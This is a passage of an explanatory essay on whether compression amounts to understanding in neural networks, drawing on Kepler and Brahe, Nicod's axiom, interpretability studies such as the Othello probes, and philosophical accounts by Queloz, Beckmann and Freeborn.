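Suppose an entry reads "Venus, 3 March, longitude 41 degrees 12 minutes", which takes 47 characters. In shorthand it might be "V 3/3 41.12", which takes 11. A reader who knows the shorthand can predict that the next day's entry will begin "V 4/3", but not which digits will follow. If Brahe measured to the nearest minute, a sixtieth of a degree, there are 21,600 possible readings, and specifying one takes 14.4 bits. If Kepler's laws predict the reading to within two minutes either way, only five possibilities remain, and specifying one takes 2.3 bits.

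The laws also need six numbers for the orbit of Venus and more for the Earth, because Brahe observed from there. Kepler stores these numbers once, however long the catalogue grows. In the description length L(M) + L(D|M), they belong to the model M along with the laws, and the small corrections belong to L(D|M). The stenographer's model is a list of abbreviations, which doesn't shorten the digits. Someone could use both methods on the same catalogue, because they shorten different parts of it.

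### Is understanding the same as compression?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin held that "comprehension is compression", a dictum Queloz and Beckmann quote. The reasoning is that data has a pattern only if it has a description shorter than the data itself, so anyone who finds a shorter description has found a pattern.

They also describe a more careful version by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in which people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they have a compact representation of it and a process for getting useful information out of that representation. The process matters because a student who can recite Kepler's laws but cannot calculate with them gets nothing useful from them.

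A zip program is an awkward case for Chaitin, because if comprehension is compression, the program comprehends every text it shrinks, at least a little. The stenographer is a harder case for Wilkenfeld's account. The shorthand catalogue and its key take up less space than Brahe's original, and they yield every position he recorded, which is useful information about the planets. Unless "useful" excludes what Brahe had already written down, the account implies that the stenographer understands the planets better than Brahe did.

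An example from logic tests the idea differently. Textbooks usually have separate symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single symbol can define them all. It means "not both", and logicians write it as ↑. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). In 1917 Jean Nicod found that one axiom, together with one rule for drawing conclusions, is enough to derive every truth of this part of logic:

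(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E))))

Hardly anyone could reason with Nicod's axiom. Even "A if and only if B" turns into a formula with 12 letters. For most purposes the axiom is harder to use than the textbooks' principles, so the shortest set of principles does not always give the best understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann, who take the example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, reply that description length includes both the principles and the statements made with them. The axiom shortens the principles but lengthens nearly everything one might say with them, so in everyday reasoning the total goes up. A logician could reduce the total by adding abbreviations for "and", "or" and "not", but that would bring back the old symbols. For someone who studies logic itself, the discovery that one symbol is enough is an advance. Whether the axiom is a good compression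 therefore depends on what one wants to describe.

The reply rescues Chaitin's dictum from Nicod but not from the stenographer, whose shorthand really does reduce the total.

### The detective story

Ilya Sutskever's claim concerns only very good compression, so the zip file and the shorthand do not refute it. Sutskever regards text as a projection of the world, so to predict text well enough, a model would have to learn about whatever produced it. Queloz and Beckmann report the example of a detective story. To predict the culprit's name reliably at the end, a model has to keep track of the facts, the lies and the motives.

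The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a model could compress detective stories very well and still be a poor detective. If a novel takes 400,000 bits and has eight equally likely suspects, a model that has solved the case saves 3 bits on the culprit's name over one that has no idea, less than one part in 100,000. Understanding people's motives would help with many other sentences too, so it would save more than 3 bits in total, but spelling, grammar and stock phrases affect almost every sentence.

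The argument is most convincing for the best possible predictor. Real training stops well short of that, so researchers have to investigate what a trained network has learned.

Nicod's axiom adds a complication, because finding a short description is different from having one. Nicod needed a deep understanding of logic to discover the axiom, but a student can copy it into a notebook without understanding any logic. A network differs somewhat from the student because it has to use what it has stored whenever it makes a prediction.

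### Which structure?

Queloz and Beckmann think compression is a sign of understanding, not understanding itself. They define understanding a domain as having a mental model of how its parts are related, one that makes it easier to predict and compress data about the domain. The compression follows from the prediction, as in arithmetic coding.

They accept that a zip program has expectations of a sort, since it exploits the tendency of some strings to recur. The stenographer, likewise, has noticed something real about Brahe's notation. They call compression "promiscuous" because people can compress the same data by grasping very different structures, as Kepler did with the planets' motion and the stenographer did with the catalogue. So when a system has compressed a set of records, we still need to ask which structure it has grasped.

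One way to find out is to change the notation and the subject separately. If a clerk translates Brahe's catalogue into Chinese, the stenographer needs new abbreviations, but Kepler's laws still work. The old abbreviations may still save space in a merchant's accounts kept in Brahe's notation, but Kepler's laws are useless there.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a similar test. A system that understands some property should keep predicting it correctly when irrelevant features change. Freeborn considers compression necessary for understanding but not sufficient, partly because networks take shortcuts. Suppose every camel in a set of training photographs stands on sand. A network could then compress the labels by learning that sand means "camel". Like the shorthand, this rule captures a regularity in the records but not the thing they are about,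 so the network would fail on a camel in a field.

The claim that understanding requires compression needs qualification. Ben understands multiplication, but for a table as small as 5 × 5, his program is longer than the list of answers. The network that learned clock arithmetic also took up a far larger file than the table it reproduced. Freeborn partly avoids this problem by asking whether a system's description has to grow in proportion to the number of examples. Neither Ben's description nor the clock network's has to.

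Queloz and Beckmann face a different difficulty. If a zip program is sensitive to the structure of repeated strings, it seems to meet their definition of understanding for that very narrow domain. They can answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that a deeper model predicts more accurately, covers more cases and is itself more compact. A program that finds repeated strings would be near the bottom, a model that has learned English grammar would be much higher, and a model that has learned about the world the sentences describe would have understood something different. This answer is consistent, but the definition sets no minimum depth, and anyone who finds it absurd to credit a zip program with any understanding will want one.

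### "Only a compressor"

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the word "compressor". They argue that if a language model compresses its training text, it only stores that text. Guest and colleagues similarly compare a network to a database. Beckmann and Queloz describe a related sceptical view, on which a language model is a very large table of which words tend to follow which.

A zip file and a stenographer's shorthand merely store data, since they return exactly what someone put into them. But one can derive infinitely many truths of logic from Nicod's axiom, most of which nobody has ever written down, and Kepler's laws give the position of Venus on nights when Brahe recorded nothing. All four are compressions, so calling a system a compression does not establish that it merely stores its data.

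Millière and Buckner describe a similar mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model trained to predict the next token does nothing except predict tokens, and so cannot reason. This confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Someone who says that a network is "only a compressor" makes the same mistake.

A more sophisticated sceptic accepts that models produce new sentences but thinks they only fill in the gaps between memorised examples. If Brahe had recorded the position of Mars on Monday and Wednesday, he could have estimated its position on Tuesday in this way, without knowing any law. Freeborn cites an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received but showed it only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby but failed on odd ones. The network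 had compressed its examples without finding the simple rule behind them. Other networks, such as the clock-arithmetic network, do find a rule, so the sceptic's description has to be checked for each network and each task.

### A network for the orbit of Mars

Freeborn sets four conditions for understanding a property of a system. Whoever or whatever understands it must have an adequate internal model of the system and be able to use that model to derive predictions. The model must track the property without memorising it, and stable links must connect the model's terms with the real things.

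To show how the conditions apply, Freeborn imagines an inventor who presents Emperor Rudolf II, Kepler's patron, with a mechanical neural network. Freeborn then builds two modern versions. Both learn from a small set of Brahe's observations of Mars, including 12 oppositions, dates when Mars stood opposite the Sun in the sky. Each version predicts where Mars will appear on a given date.

The baseline version learns one curve for longitude and another for latitude. It reproduces the recorded positions and fills in positions for the dates between them. Freeborn credits it with capturing some real regularities, such as how often the Earth overtakes Mars, and therefore with a minimal kind of understanding. But the curves don't represent the orbit itself, so nobody can read the orbit's shape from them.

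The Keplerian version adjusts a few numbers that describe an elliptical orbit, including its period, orientation and eccentricity. Fixed formulas then turn the planet's place on the ellipse into a direction in the sky. The fit gave a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity of 0.096, compared with modern figures of about 687 days and 0.093. An eccentricity of 0.093 puts the Sun 9.3 per cent of the way from the centre of the ellipse to one end of its long axis. The orbit is almost a circle, 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long.

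If someone asked about Venus, the baseline would have to learn two new curves from scratch, while the Keplerian version could keep all its formulas and would need only new numbers for the ellipse.

This example clearly illustrates two ways to compress the same records, but it is weak evidence about what networks discover. Freeborn supplied the ellipse, the central Sun and the law of equal areas, and concedes that it is therefore debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network. An ordinary curve-fitting program could have found the remaining numbers. The network that learned clock arithmetic is better evidence, because nobody designed it to put numbers on circles.

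### Real but fractured

Freeborn argues that networks often do understand things, but in fragments. Under Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", a typical network captures real regularities through a patchwork of local rules, often in terms that do not match the natural variables of the subject. A small change to an input can then move it from a rule that works to one that does not. Freeborn's examples include the heuristics that some language models use for arithmetic.

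Freeborn adopts the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's way of distinguishing a unified theory from a patchwork. In a unified theory, evidence for one part supports the others. If Ben correctly multiplies 67 by 89, that is some reason to trust him on 68 × 89, because he uses the same steps for both. If Anna had memorised a few large products, one correct answer would be no evidence that the next was right. A network that has memorised its training sums is like Anna in this respect, and it becomes more like Ben once it has learned a general procedure.

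Freeborn gives several reasons why patchworks should be common. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of them not unified. Training improves the network in small steps, so it tends to reach a workable patchwork before a general rule. Once the errors are small, little pushes the network towards a simpler arrangement, though weight decay did so in clock arithmetic.

Queloz and Beckmann add a social explanation for the difference between networks and people. People have to convince others that they can be trusted, and they have to teach. A few principles serve both purposes, and Kepler could state his three laws in a minute. They express the trade-off as

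L(future data | M) + λL(M)

where a larger λ means a stronger preference for a simple model. A system under pressure only to predict has little reason to keep M simple, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to pass on.

The fractured hypothesis is hard to refute, since Freeborn says only that fragmentation is typical. It also does not sharply distinguish networks from people. A physicist does not solve Newton's equations to catch a ball, and Freeborn suspects that most human understanding is similarly fragmented into tacit rules.

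### Concepts, facts and principles

In their earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz divide a language model's understanding into three tiers, according to what it connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's answers as well as responding to the topic.

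*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, and can include tracking facts that change. The best evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs, so a single move can change the colour of many squares. A team led by Kenneth Li trained a transformer only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any image of the board. The network predicted legal moves almost perfectly, even when the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training.

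Li's team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, and the best had an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A simple probe seemed not to work until Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", since the network recorded the board from the point of view of the player about to move. When either team altered the network's record of a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

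A stenographer could have shortened these lists of moves by finding common sequences. The network had also learned about the board, which appears nowhere in the lists. Sutskever's argument predicts this, though the game has only 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information. Later researchers found that even in this simple setting the network also relied on many local rules, and that some neurons track how far the game has progressed. The network seemed to use its record of the board less in the final moves.

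*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that learned clock arithmetic, which they think meets most of the conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. They distinguish this "crystallised" grasp of a principle, which is fixed once training ends, from the "fluid" ability to work out a new principle while solving a problem.

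A single model can use mechanisms from every tier, along with memorised text and crude shortcuts, and these often run in parallel. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of simple arguments. But the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion is absurd, such as "some apples are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to the content and outweigh the circuit. People have a similar bias. Because a model's mechanisms can compete in this way, it can contain the right principle and still give the wrong answer, or give the right answer without using the principle.

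### Does understanding need an explanation?

Kepler could predict the planets' positions but could not explain why their orbits were ellipses. Newton explained this by deriving the ellipses from his laws of motion and gravity. Some philosophers, including Henk de Regt, hold that understanding a phenomenon means having an explanation of it. On that view, a network that only predicts a phenomenon does not understand it, however accurate its predictions are.

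Queloz and Beckmann reply that explaining is mainly a way to pass a mental model to someone else. A chess grandmaster may judge a position correctly without being able to put the reasons into words. In people, a good explanation is strong evidence of understanding, but the understanding exists before the explanation.

This meets the demand that a system be able to explain itself, but only partly meets the demand that it grasp why things happen. "What if" questions are a better test of that. If the Sun were twice as massive, Newton's laws imply that Mars would complete an orbit of the same size in 486 days instead of 687. Kepler's laws do not include the Sun's mass, so they cannot be used to predict this change. Queloz and Beckmann count success with such questions as a sign of understanding. Freeborn mentions a causal kind of understanding, which would require correct predictions about the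 effects of interventions, but leaves it for later work. A network could therefore meet Freeborn's four conditions by learning reliable correlations.

### Does it need reference or experience?

Another objection is that a language model's words are not about anything. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would go from symbol to symbol without ever learning what they stand for. As Millière and Buckner report, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model trained only on text likewise cannot learn what words mean.

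One reply draws on Saul Kripke's theory of names. A person who has never seen Venus can still talk about it, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the people who named the planet. A model trained on those speakers' texts might inherit the connection. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as others did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since it reproduces existing usage. Others answer that mechanical repetition is enough. Another reply is that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words, which is how the phrase "perpetual motion machine" can have a meaning even though nobody can point to one.

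The "V" in the stenographer's shorthand refers to Venus just as surely as the name does in Kepler's writings, but the stenographer need not understand how Venus moves. So even if a model's words do refer to things in the world, the model might still not understand those things.

Millière and Buckner explain a stricter requirement for a model's internal states. A state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. The state must also be capable of being wrong, which many philosophers explain by what evolution or training selected it to do. The record of the Othello board does well by these standards. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that language models can acquire states with the function of representing the world when companies train them further on human ratings that reward factual accuracy. They conclude that a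 model needs neither a body nor senses for this, and that having them would not be enough.

Kepler had poor eyesight, and he discovered that Mars's orbit is an ellipse by working through Brahe's figures rather than by observing the planet himself. But he had seen the night sky and knew what the figures measured, so his case shows only that records can contain the decisive regularity.

If "experience" means consciousness, the accounts in this debate mostly set it aside. Queloz and Beckmann deny that understanding is a special feeling, and Freeborn deliberately defines it in a way that could apply to machines. Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. In 1595 Kepler was overjoyed because he thought he had discovered that the distances between the planets followed from five regular solids nested inside one another, but he was wrong. Someone who reserves the word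 "understand" for conscious insight can accept all this and still refuse to apply the word to a network. Neither how well the network compresses its data nor the representation of the board that researchers found inside the Othello model would then matter.
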